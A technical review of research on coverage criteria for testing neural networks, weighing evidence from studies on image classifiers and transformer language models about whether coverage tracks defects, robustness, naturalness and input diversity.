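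The term also evens out activity within each image, which could make the images' activity patterns more alike. A test set can also reach high coverage by having different images activate different neurons, which is closer to what a tester wants. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a related criticism of coverage itself, that one picture with both a vehicle and a stop sign can activate the neurons for both, leaving a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone, and neither untested.

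The team used four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two self-driving networks. They set λ to 0 or a power of ten from 1 to 100,000. They also varied the targeted layer, PGD's pixel limit and CW's confidence setting. These combinations gave 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They measured coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value. It rose from 16.8% to about 26% for FCNet10, a ten-layer MNIST network, but by only about one percentage point for ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 network. At a threshold of 0.75, average coverage on Dave2, one of the driving networks, fell by 16% of its original value.

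### Defects, naturalness and impartiality

Harel-Canada and colleagues judged each test set by three outcomes. One was defect detection, which is the attack's success rate, or the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the driving networks, they divided steering angles into 25 bands of 2 degrees and treated each band as a class.

Naturalness is how realistic the altered images look. The team measured it with two scores developed for computer-generated images, both based on the Inception-v3 classifier. The Inception Score is high if the classifier recognizes each image confidently and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the classifier's internal features on the altered images with those on the originals, and lower is better. With a single feature, FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard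 deviations. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on the originals, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the altered images, FID is 4 + 1 = 5. An unaltered set scores 0, so here FID measures closeness to the originals more than realism in general.

Output impartiality is how evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes. If *P* is the share of predictions for a class, the score is

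impartiality = −(sum over classes of *P* × ln *P*) ÷ ln(number of classes)

If there are four classes and the predictions for 100 images split evenly between two of them, the sum is 2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69. Dividing 0.69 by ln 4, or 1.39, gives 0.5.

| Predictions per class | Impartiality |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.68 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 |

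Impartiality does not depend on whether the predictions are right. Each test set starts with the same number of images per class, so if an attack fails on every image, impartiality stays close to 1, which is a good score even though the attack caused no errors.

### What the correlations show

For each network, attack and threshold, Harel-Canada and colleagues correlated coverage with each outcome. In the table, a correlation is favourable if higher coverage went with a better score. They measured naturalness with two scores, but only for four networks, because the scores don't suit digits on a blank background.

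| Outcome | Favourable | Unfavourable | No value | Favourable, beyond 0.7 | Unfavourable, beyond 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 23 | 33 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Naturalness | 20 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Output impartiality | 39 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

They set out to test whether coverage has a strong positive correlation with each outcome, and it clearly doesn't. In their abstract, they go further and state that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. Only the claim about naturalness has much support in the table. The counts also include many correlations too weak to be statistically significant.

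For defects, the 33 to 23 split is weak evidence, because 56 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the four thresholds use the same test sets. The sign of the correlation also depends on the network. Under the CW attack with a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 for FCNet10 and −0.23 for the five-layer FCNet5. The ResNet56 results go against the paper's conclusion under both attacks, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

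The naturalness results are more consistent. Of two ResNet56 test sets, the one with higher coverage (0.33 versus 0.29) had a lower Inception Score (1.48 versus 1.97) and a higher FID (2.96 versus 0.10). But on DenseNet121, the other CIFAR-10 network, the Inception Score improved with coverage at every threshold under CW. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that raising coverage invariably raises FID, but 8 of their 32 correlations between coverage and FID are negative, most of them weakly.

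*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) provides separate evidence that realistic inputs don't tend to achieve higher coverage. Across eight networks, three test generators and four coverage measures, inputs that failed a validity check reached at least as much coverage as valid ones 72% of the time.

Nearly twice as many of the correlations between coverage and impartiality are favourable as unfavourable, which contradicts the abstract. Harel-Canada had called this the thesis's most favourable finding for neuron coverage, but noted that over half of the positive correlations were weak and not significant. Some of the apparent benefit may just reflect failed attacks. Coverage's correlation with impartiality has the opposite sign from its correlation with defects in 33 of the 50 settings where both correlations exist and are nonzero.

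The main evidence for bias comes from a separate experiment. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage for each MNIST digit and found that 8s usually activated the most neurons and 6s the fewest. They predicted that raising coverage would make the network more likely to classify other digits as 8s. They then altered 300 digits, 30 of each kind, which raised coverage by about 40% of its original value. The network classified 45% of the altered digits as 8s. *NCCR* (2025) also calls it unreasonable to raise coverage blindly, because coverage differs between classes.

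The paper gives this test set an impartiality of 0.26, which is impossible, because the score would be 0.30 even if the other 55% of predictions had all gone to one class. The thesis gives 0.74 for the same experiment, and 1 − 0.74 is 0.26. The predictions did become skewed, but far less than the published score suggests. The result also comes from one network and one test set, and the published comparison is with unaltered digits, so an attack without the coverage term might favour 8s as well. In the thesis, however, impartiality did fall as λ rose.

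### Coverage or a distracted attack?

The added coverage term competes with the attack's goal of causing errors. Average attack success fell from 65% with λ at 0 to 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000. Rewarding an irrelevant property, such as a bluer picture, might have had the same effect. The drop therefore shows that the attack got worse at causing errors, but not that images with high coverage are worse at exposing them.

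The objection applies to naturalness too. CW penalizes large changes to an image, but this penalty has little relative weight when λ is large, so the images should look less natural regardless of what the new term rewards.

Competition can't be the whole explanation, though. If a higher λ steadily raised coverage and lowered success, the correlations with defects would be clearly negative, but most are weak. Other settings probably affect the correlations too. A looser pixel limit, for example, lets PGD cause more errors and may also activate more neurons. Because the published correlations pool these settings, they could hide a benefit of coverage as easily as a harm. A better control would add an equally strong term that leaves coverage unchanged, then compare test sets with the same λ and pixel limit.

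Harel-Canada and colleagues answer that the term doesn't necessarily harm the attack, since about 23% of their test sets had a 100% success rate. That shows the two aims can coexist, but many of those sets may have had a low λ. They also say that they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and that they don't consider coverage useless.

Their best answer is a check on test sets from DeepXplore and DeepTest. None of the correlations for DeepXplore supported coverage, and only one for DeepTest did, the one with impartiality at a threshold of 0.5. DeepXplore has the same problem of competing aims, and Pei and colleagues found fewer disagreements when the coverage term was on. DeepTest is a better check because it uses coverage to guide changes such as rotation, without an adversarial attack. But both tools turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering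 labels, so their tests were poor for reasons that may have little to do with coverage.

### Adversarial success as a measure of faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues chose standard attacks because these attacks are efficient and can produce natural-looking images. But an attack's success rate depends heavily on its strength. The rate also measures how many images fool the network rather than how many distinct weaknesses it has, so one weakness could account for all 100 failures in a test set.

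Coverage-based testing also assumes that inputs exercising the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together, so a tester needs only a few inputs for each part. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues (2021) point out that adversarial inputs break this assumption, because a tiny change can turn a pass into a failure. They doubt that coverage helps find faults with natural inputs either. The Harel-Canada experiment can't settle that, because it didn't select unaltered photographs by coverage and then count the network's mistakes on them.

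### A reply from supporters of coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, agree that plain neuron coverage is a poor measure, but propose another coverage measure, NLC, which has no activation threshold. For each layer, NLC adds up the absolute values of the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs and divides by the square of the number of neurons in the layer. It then sums the results over all layers.

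They tested it without an adversarial attack. Their program started with 1,000 test images and repeatedly applied changes such as blurring, rotation and brightening. It kept an altered image if the change stayed within set limits and coverage rose. The table shows results for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Evenness is an entropy score like impartiality, but it covers only the wrong answers, so images the network classified correctly can't inflate it.

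| Images | Guide | Failures / images kept | Failure rate | FID | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random changes | 4,730 / 10,000 | 47% | 185.6 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 59% | 176.6 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 87% | 167.9 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | Random changes | 6,448 / 10,000 | 64% | 131.9 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | Neuron coverage | 3,309 / 4,157 | 80% | 99.4 | 0.91 |
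| ImageNet | NLC | 9,975 / 10,000 | nearly 100% | 98.9 | 0.88 |

Even plain neuron coverage beat random changes on failure rate, FID and evenness, which is the opposite of what Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded. But it found fewer failures in total, because few images raised coverage. The random baseline was also weak. Its changes had no size limit, which would tend to worsen FID, and the program could try up to 50 changes before keeping a coverage-guided image but kept the first random one. Random changes under the same limits would have been a fairer baseline.

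Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron's outputs on two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but then the order of the tests matters. The final value is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, but 100 if 10 and −10 do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop, though Kim and colleagues accept that it can still guide a program that generates tests.

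## Whether coverage tracks robustness, faults or input diversity

Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised coverage, while other teams measured it across many test sets or networks and checked whether it rose with failures, robustness or input diversity. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. These teams found little connection for the measures from DeepXplore and DeepGauge. Two newer measures, geometric diversity and neural coverage (NLC), have shown stronger connections, though researchers still dispute part of the evidence for NLC.

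### Test-set size

Correlations between coverage and failures are easy to misread, because a larger test set usually has more of both. Suppose a network misclassifies about 10% of all images, and a tester measures neuron coverage on four random test sets.

| Test set | Images | Neuron coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 11 |
| B | 100 | 44% | 9 |
| C | 1,000 | 60% | 102 |
| D | 1,000 | 63% | 98 |

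Coverage and failures have a correlation of 0.98 over the four sets, but C and D have more failures than A and B only because they are ten times larger. When two sets are the same size, the one with higher coverage has slightly fewer failures.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes found the same problem with ordinary programs. Among suites with the same number of tests, code coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with a suite's ability to detect faults.

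The early DeepGauge experiments didn't control for test-set size, since Ma and colleagues doubled the test set when they added adversarial images. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of size in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a 20-layer network had a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.5%. The increase from adversarial images is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the measure responds to failures.

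### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size on nine combinations of network and data, including two driving networks, a speech recognizer and two ImageNet classifiers. For each combination and each way of altering inputs, they built 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing natural and altered inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of altered inputs.

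None of the five measures from DeepXplore and DeepGauge did well. K-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of 29 comparisons, and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, but reached 0.4 in only five comparisons. Results for sets of 100 and 500 inputs were similar.

The sign of the correlation could also depend on the coverage measure. For one driving network, the share of altered inputs, which were pictures with parts blocked out, had a correlation of −0.99 with k-multisection coverage and 0.81 with strong activation coverage. Blocking out parts of a scene may make a network's activity less varied within its usual range while pushing some neurons above that range.

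In 2019, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* had offered an explanation for the weak results: adversarial inputs occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into sections, so an input that reaches a new section isn't especially likely to be adversarial.

Because ordinary mistakes matter more to most testers, Chen and colleagues built another 500 sets for each network from natural inputs alone. They correlated each set's coverage with the share of its inputs that the network got wrong. All 61 correlations were between −0.21 and 0.20, and about three quarters were not statistically significant.

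Chen and colleagues put this down to the small number of natural mistakes, which leaves little difference between sets. But random sets of the same size have similar failure rates even when the network is less accurate. One of the ImageNet classifiers was wrong on 35% of photographs, but the rate in a random set of 1,000 would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of that. The experiment shows that coverage doesn't pick up small chance differences in failure rate, but it didn't test what happens when a tester deliberately chooses the 1,000 photographs with the highest coverage.

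Surprise coverage, another measure in the study, did better on the mixed sets. It measures how much the network's activity on each test input differs from its activity on the training data, divides the range of these differences into sections, and calculates the share of sections that the test set reaches. On MNIST, one version had correlations of 0.91 or more with the share of adversarial images. That version did reasonably well on five of the nine combinations.

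However, the tester has to choose the upper limit of the range. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most unusual 10% of inputs, the MNIST correlations fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. For the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, they fell from at least 0.54 to about −0.85. Even with the original limit, the same version of surprise coverage had no correlation above 0.12 with the share of mistakes on natural inputs. It seems better at detecting altered inputs than at predicting ordinary errors.

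### Coverage and robustness

A network is robust if small changes to an input rarely change its answer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the successful adversarial images from a different attack, for a total of 100 networks.

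They measured eight kinds of coverage on the standard test sets and estimated robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how much an attacker would have to change an image to fool the network, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, so lower is better.

Dong and colleagues found Kendall correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 for neuron coverage and CLEVER robustness scores. Kendall's correlation is the share of network pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage would have the lower robustness score in about 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation was for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10, and it was weak.

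These results are weaker evidence against coverage than they may seem. Every network ran the same test images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks rather than the choice of tests. Tests that run more of a program's lines make it more reliable only if a programmer fixes the failures they reveal.

Dong and colleagues compared how much each set of adversarial images raised coverage with how much retraining on those images improved robustness. They found no positive correlation for any coverage measure, and a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. With only 42 retrained networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, they could easily have missed a weak benefit. The correlations also varied between network designs, and those for one family often had the opposite sign to the others.

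Yan and colleagues also studied retraining in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). They used DeepHunter, a tool that randomly rotates, blurs, brightens or otherwise alters images and looks for changes that raise coverage. They built a series of training sets, at each step adding misclassified images that raised coverage. Retraining on successive sets did not steadily improve the networks by any of the study's measures of quality.

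Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding a larger network and a satellite image dataset, and got the same result. But each training set in the series is larger than the last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of training set size.

Yang and colleagues added a more direct comparison. They retrained some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that didn't. If coverage identifies more useful tests, the first group should improve more. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, most of which describe how well the network resists adversarial images or how large and robust the successful attacks are.

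The *p*-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so a modest difference remains possible. The two groups of images can also differ in number, because the procedure keeps every altered image that qualifies. Still, this is the most direct evidence in these studies about what coverage adds once a tester knows that an image causes a failure, and it does not support preferring the images that raise coverage.

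Both teams also compared DeepHunter with gradient-based attacks. In the replication, the attacks caused significantly more misclassifications. The two approaches found different failures. Retraining on images from the attacks made networks less accurate on DeepHunter's images, and the failures remained even when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to pixel changes such as brightness and noise.

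A tester who used only attacks would therefore miss some weaknesses. This is a good reason to test with several kinds of altered image, but not necessarily to measure coverage, because random changes of the same kinds might reveal the same weaknesses without coverage guidance.

### Counting faults instead of failures

A high failure count can come from a single weakness. Suppose one test set contains 30 misclassified digits, of which 28 are 4s with nearly closed tops that the network classifies as 9s, and two are faint 7s that it classifies as 1s. Another set of the same size contains only 12 misclassified digits, but they are of nine different kinds, so it reveals nine problems instead of two. A tester who looks only for a high failure rate will prefer the first set and may keep collecting 4s with nearly closed tops.

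In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults in a network by grouping similar failures. They collect every training and test image that the network misclassifies and use VGG-16, a separate photograph classifier, to turn each image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features. They add the true class and the network's wrong answer to each list of numbers, compress the lists, and find dense clusters among them. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

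| Network and images | Misclassified images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 9,270 | 85 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 11,296 | 137 |
| LeNet-4, clothing pictures | 6,793 | 141 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 |
| LeNet-5, photographs of house numbers | 3,160 | 147 |

The two counts can differ greatly. LeNet-1 misclassified almost four times as many images as the 12-layer network, but its failures formed fewer clusters.

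The number of clusters depends partly on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several settings and chose the ones that separated the clusters best, according to two standard scores and their own inspection. For each network, they discarded between 56 and 213 test images that didn't fit any cluster. This removes noise but can hide rare faults, since an isolated failure may be the only example of a serious problem.

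It also makes sense to call a cluster a fault only if it has a common cause. To validate the clusters, the team retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in a cluster, then tested them on the remaining 15%. They did this only for the ten largest clusters because many of the others were too small.

Retraining on most of a cluster's images and testing on the rest gives better evidence that the cluster is useful for retraining than that its images share a cause. If they do share a cause, retraining should help with the rest, but training on one kind of image usually helps with similar images, whatever caused the original mistakes. Some clusters may mostly reflect which classes the network confused. Ten classes give 90 possible combinations of true class and wrong answer, close to the 85 clusters for LeNet-5.

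Despite these weaknesses, the cluster count suits the purpose of testing better than the failure count does, because finding the same kind of mistake again does not increase it.

### Geometric diversity

If faults correspond to different kinds of image, a varied test set should find more of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured variety with geometric diversity. Let *V* be a table with one row of VGG-16 features for each image in the set, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

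geometric diversity = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ)

where *V*ᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. The result is the square of the volume that the rows span when we draw them as arrows from a common point.

With two images and two features, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If the images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the arrows are at right angles and span a square with an area of 1, so the diversity is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6), its arrow is the same length but points in a direction closer to that of the first. The area falls to 0.6 and the diversity to 0.36. If the two images have identical features, the diversity is 0.

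Geometric diversity compares the images in a set with each other, unlike the pixel distance that Pei and colleagues used. It doesn't require running the network under test, which helps if the tester has no access to its neurons. But a single duplicate reduces the score to zero, so the tester must remove duplicates first, and a set can't contain more images than there are features. The score also depends on the length of each image's feature vector. Doubling all the features of one image would quadruple the score, even though the image would be no more different in kind from the others.

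On natural images, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that sets with higher geometric diversity tended to contain more faults, as estimated by the clusters. The coverage measures did not correlate with faults or diversity.

The result depended on which outcome was measured. In preliminary experiments, the team used the share of misclassified images instead of the number of clusters, and neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with it. Diversity seems to spread failures over more clusters without making failures more common, which is what a tester with limited time would want.

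The comparison is biased towards diversity, however, because the team used VGG-16's features both to measure diversity and to form the clusters. A set of images that varies widely in these features will tend to reach more clusters, even if the clusters have little to do with the causes of the mistakes. Neuron coverage comes from the network under test, so it lacks this advantage. A fairer test would form the clusters with an unrelated network or use deliberately planted faults.

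*DeepGD* (2023) applies the idea to choosing tests by searching for sets that combine high geometric diversity with images the network is uncertain about. It selected sets with more faults than the methods it was compared with did, but the study also estimated faults by clustering misclassified images, so the same doubts about what a cluster represents apply.

### Neural coverage

NLC is the best-supported attempt to rescue the idea of measuring coverage inside the network. Yuan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat each neuron as a separate unit that is either on or off, because the neurons in a layer respond to an image together and their outputs vary continuously. Their measure therefore uses the covariances between neurons' outputs. For a network whose layers each have *m* neurons (*m* can differ between layers),

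NLC = sum over layers of (sum over all *i* and *j* of |cov(*i*, *j*)|) ÷ *m*²

where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of neurons *i* and *j*, and cov(*i*, *i*) is the variance of neuron *i*.

Here is an invented example with one layer of two neurons, A and B, and two test sets of four inputs each.

| Input | Set 1: A | Set 1: B | Set 2: A | Set 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
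| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron has a mean output of 1 in both sets, and every output is 1 away from the mean, so all the variances are 1. To get the covariance, we multiply A's difference from its mean by B's for each input and take the average. In set 1, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the covariance is 0. In set 2, all four products are 1, so the covariance is 1.

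NLC is therefore (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5 for set 1 and (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1 for set 2. This distinguishes the two sets, whereas neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 is 100% for both. But NLC is higher for set 2, which contains only two patterns of activity, than for set 1, which contains all four. This is because NLC adds up absolute covariances, so correlation between neurons raises the score even when it makes the activity less varied.

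Kim and colleagues make the related objection that very different relationships between neurons can have the same total, and suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances instead. In the example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 for set 1 and 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for set 2, so the more varied set ranks first. This applies the operation used in geometric diversity to the network's own neurons. The determinant takes more computation than the total, though, and is always zero if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests.

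### The evidence for NLC

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether NLC responds to the variety of tests or just to their number. They compared the ordinary test set with two sets made by repeatedly adding random noise to only 100 of its images. One was as large as the test set, and the other was ten times larger. The table shows how much each set raised coverage above the level reached by the training data, for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10.

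| Measure | 10,000 test images | 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0.75% | 1.14% | 2.10% |
| k-multisection, *k* = 100 | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% |
| Strong activation | 0% | 0.97% | 2.62% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The three older measures rose most with the largest set, even though it contained noisy copies of only 100 pictures. NLC rose most with the ordinary test set, and it ranked the sets in the same order for all six combinations of image classifier and dataset, and for a text classifier. These results favor NLC because they show that many near-copies don't easily inflate it.

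Kim and colleagues question whether the ordinary test set is more varied. For each set, they counted how often neurons had outputs of different sizes, then measured the difference between these distributions, with zero meaning a match. Noisy sets based on 100 random images differed from the full test set by only about 0.00006. For sets based on 100 images of a similar kind, the difference was almost 200 times larger.

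This shows that "more diverse" depends on the measure of diversity. Two sets can have similar output distributions and still differ greatly in what the pictures show. For most testing purposes, 10,000 different photographs are more varied than noisy copies of 100, so Yuan and colleagues' ordering seems reasonable.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether NLC rises with failures. On the 50-layer network, CIFAR-10 test images altered with a standard attack raised NLC by 8.6 above its level for the training data, while the unaltered images raised it by 1.0. The increase was also several times larger for the attacked images on the two other networks they tried. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage rose too, as they had in the DeepGauge experiments.

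To find out what the measures were responding to, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images in the same ways but kept only changes that left the network's answers the same. With one of the two attacks, these images raised boundary coverage by 3.3%, while the full set of 10,000 unaltered images didn't raise it at all. Boundary coverage therefore responds to alterations even when they cause no failures. NLC rose by only 0.13 to 0.20 on the altered images, less than on the full test set. They consider this the right order because the altered set is smaller and causes no new mistakes.

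Kim and colleagues disagree with that standard because an altered image that leaves the answer unchanged may still bring the network close to a mistake, which makes the image a useful test. They took 101 versions of a CIFAR-10 network with planted faults, such as mistakes a developer might make in the training settings, and counted how many of these versions each test set could detect. The ordinary test images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it gives no reason to assume they are worse.

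They also object to equating coverage with the ability to reveal failures. In ordinary software, one test that crashes a program may run very few lines of code, while a thorough suite that passes runs most of them. By this argument, a set of only adversarial images need not have high coverage, and a coverage measure that gives it a high score isn't necessarily better.

The critics accept the design of Yuan and colleagues' test-generation experiment, which remains the strongest evidence for NLC despite its weak random baseline. Some other measures also did well. On ImageNet, TensorFuzz's clustering measure led to 7,902 failures among 10,000 images, compared with 9,975 for NLC. K-multisection coverage could not guide test generation, because the program found no acceptable change that raised it.

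NLC's success may not come from its measurements of the hidden layers. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the NLC total for every network and dataset they checked, because NLC adds up the layers without adjusting for the size of their outputs. The last layer appears to hold the class scores, since Yuan and colleagues list exactly 990 more neurons for each ImageNet classifier than for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, which is the difference between 1,000 classes and 10.

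If so, NLC mostly measures how widely the network's final scores vary, which a tester could measure without recording any hidden neurons. Repeating the experiment with only the last layer, and then with every layer except the last, would show whether the hidden layers add anything.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by planted faults, and by real ones once researchers have collected enough. They also suggest building a series of test sets, each containing the one before, and checking how strongly a measure responds as the sets improve. Size is again a problem here, because each set is larger than the last. Researchers could correct for this by building a second series that adds the same number of randomly chosen tests at each step, then comparing the two.

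## Coverage criteria on transformer language models

Most of the coverage experiments described so far used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models. Coverage usually differed between a varied set of texts and a repetitive one, but barely differed between inputs that caused errors and inputs with harmless typos. Earlier studies with more favourable results did not include the second comparison.

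The team used three kinds of transformer. Encoder-only models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) turn a text into numbers that a classifier can use. Decoder-only models (GPT-2 and LLaMA) generate text one token at a time, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. The models range in size from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to LLaMA, a 2023 model with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned the models on four classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and also tested translation and summarization. They report similar results for BERT, T5 and Llama-2, but these models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

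### What to measure, and at what cost

Like the vision transformers that RepTran repairs, a language transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network. Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each block as neurons:

- the combined outputs of the attention heads
- the same outputs after the layer's final set of weights
- the middle layer of the feed-forward network
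- the feed-forward network's output

In BERT, this gives 768 + 768 + 3,072 + 768 = 5,376 neurons per block, or 64,512 in its 12 blocks. The same rule gives about 745,000 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The team left out queries, keys and values, which attention uses to decide what each token takes from the others, because they are intermediate steps. But the team suggests that future criteria include them, since they may carry more information about errors.

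Each neuron has a separate output for every token, so testers must also decide how to combine these outputs. Suppose a neuron's outputs on a four-token text are 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, the maximum is 2.0 and the last output is 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.5 the neuron is active by the first two rules but not the third. Ren and colleagues use the average, which can miss a strong response to one token in a long text. If the text had four more tokens with outputs of 0.1, the average would fall to 0.35 and the neuron would count as inactive, despite responding just as strongly to the third token. A single misspelled word can change a model's answer, and averaging may hide the neurons that respond to it.

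Some criteria can require too much computation. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage need each neuron's range on the training data. Ren and colleagues could include them because each of their tasks has a limited training set, such as 120,000 news stories. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, rejected all three because running a general-purpose model on its whole training corpus would take too long. They kept top-k coverage, which Ren and colleagues dropped because they considered it too computationally demanding. Ren and colleagues' decision is odd because, by their own formulas, ranking the neurons in a layer takes less computation than NLC, which needs the covariance of every pair. These exclusions leave the two studies with only neuron coverage and NLC in common.

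Causality-aware coverage, from 2023, is the newest of the seven criteria. It treats each connection between neurons in adjacent layers as a possible cause and effect, and measures the share of connections that the test inputs reveal. To check a connection from neuron *x* to neuron *y*, the program first reduces the influence on *y* of other neurons whose outputs vary with those of *x*. It then recalculates *y* and tests whether *x* and *y* are still statistically dependent. When Ren and colleagues applied this criterion to three layers per model, the original test sets revealed only 1% to 3% of the connections.

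### Harmless noise as a control

Ren and colleagues started their first experiment with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They used three attacks to make 5,000 adversarial versions, changing characters or words until the model answered wrongly. They also made 5,000 noisy versions with the same kinds of change, but kept only changes that left the answer the same. In one example, the model judged whether two questions were equivalent. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change its judgement, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

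A typo can push a neuron outside its usual range whether or not it changes the answer, so coverage gains from adversarial texts need to be compared with gains from the noisy versions. On Llama-2, adding adversarial texts from one attack raised strong activation coverage from 45.1% to 68.0%, which would look like strong support for coverage without that comparison. The table shows how many percentage points each set added to coverage on the classification tasks.

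| Measure | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: errors | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: errors | T5: noise | T5: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| k-multisection, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
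| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The average advantage of errors over noise is 0.32% in the abstract, 0.28% in the results text, and 0.23 percentage points when calculated from the published increases for all criteria and settings. Whichever figure is right, noise accounts for about 95% of the increase. A tester therefore can't conclude from a jump in coverage that newly added inputs exposed errors.

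Averaging measures with very different ranges hides two larger differences. In decoder-only models, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose about twice as much with errors as with noise, and causality-aware coverage rose several times as much. Both differences were statistically significant over five repeated samples. These measures may respond to something about the errors themselves, or the adversarial texts may contain more changes, since an attack keeps editing until the answer is wrong. Ren and colleagues don't report how many words changed in each set, so a stricter control would match the number of edits as well as the kind.

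### Varied texts and balanced categories

Coverage did better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. One set had 5,000 altered copies and the other had more. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies, and they report that order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting.

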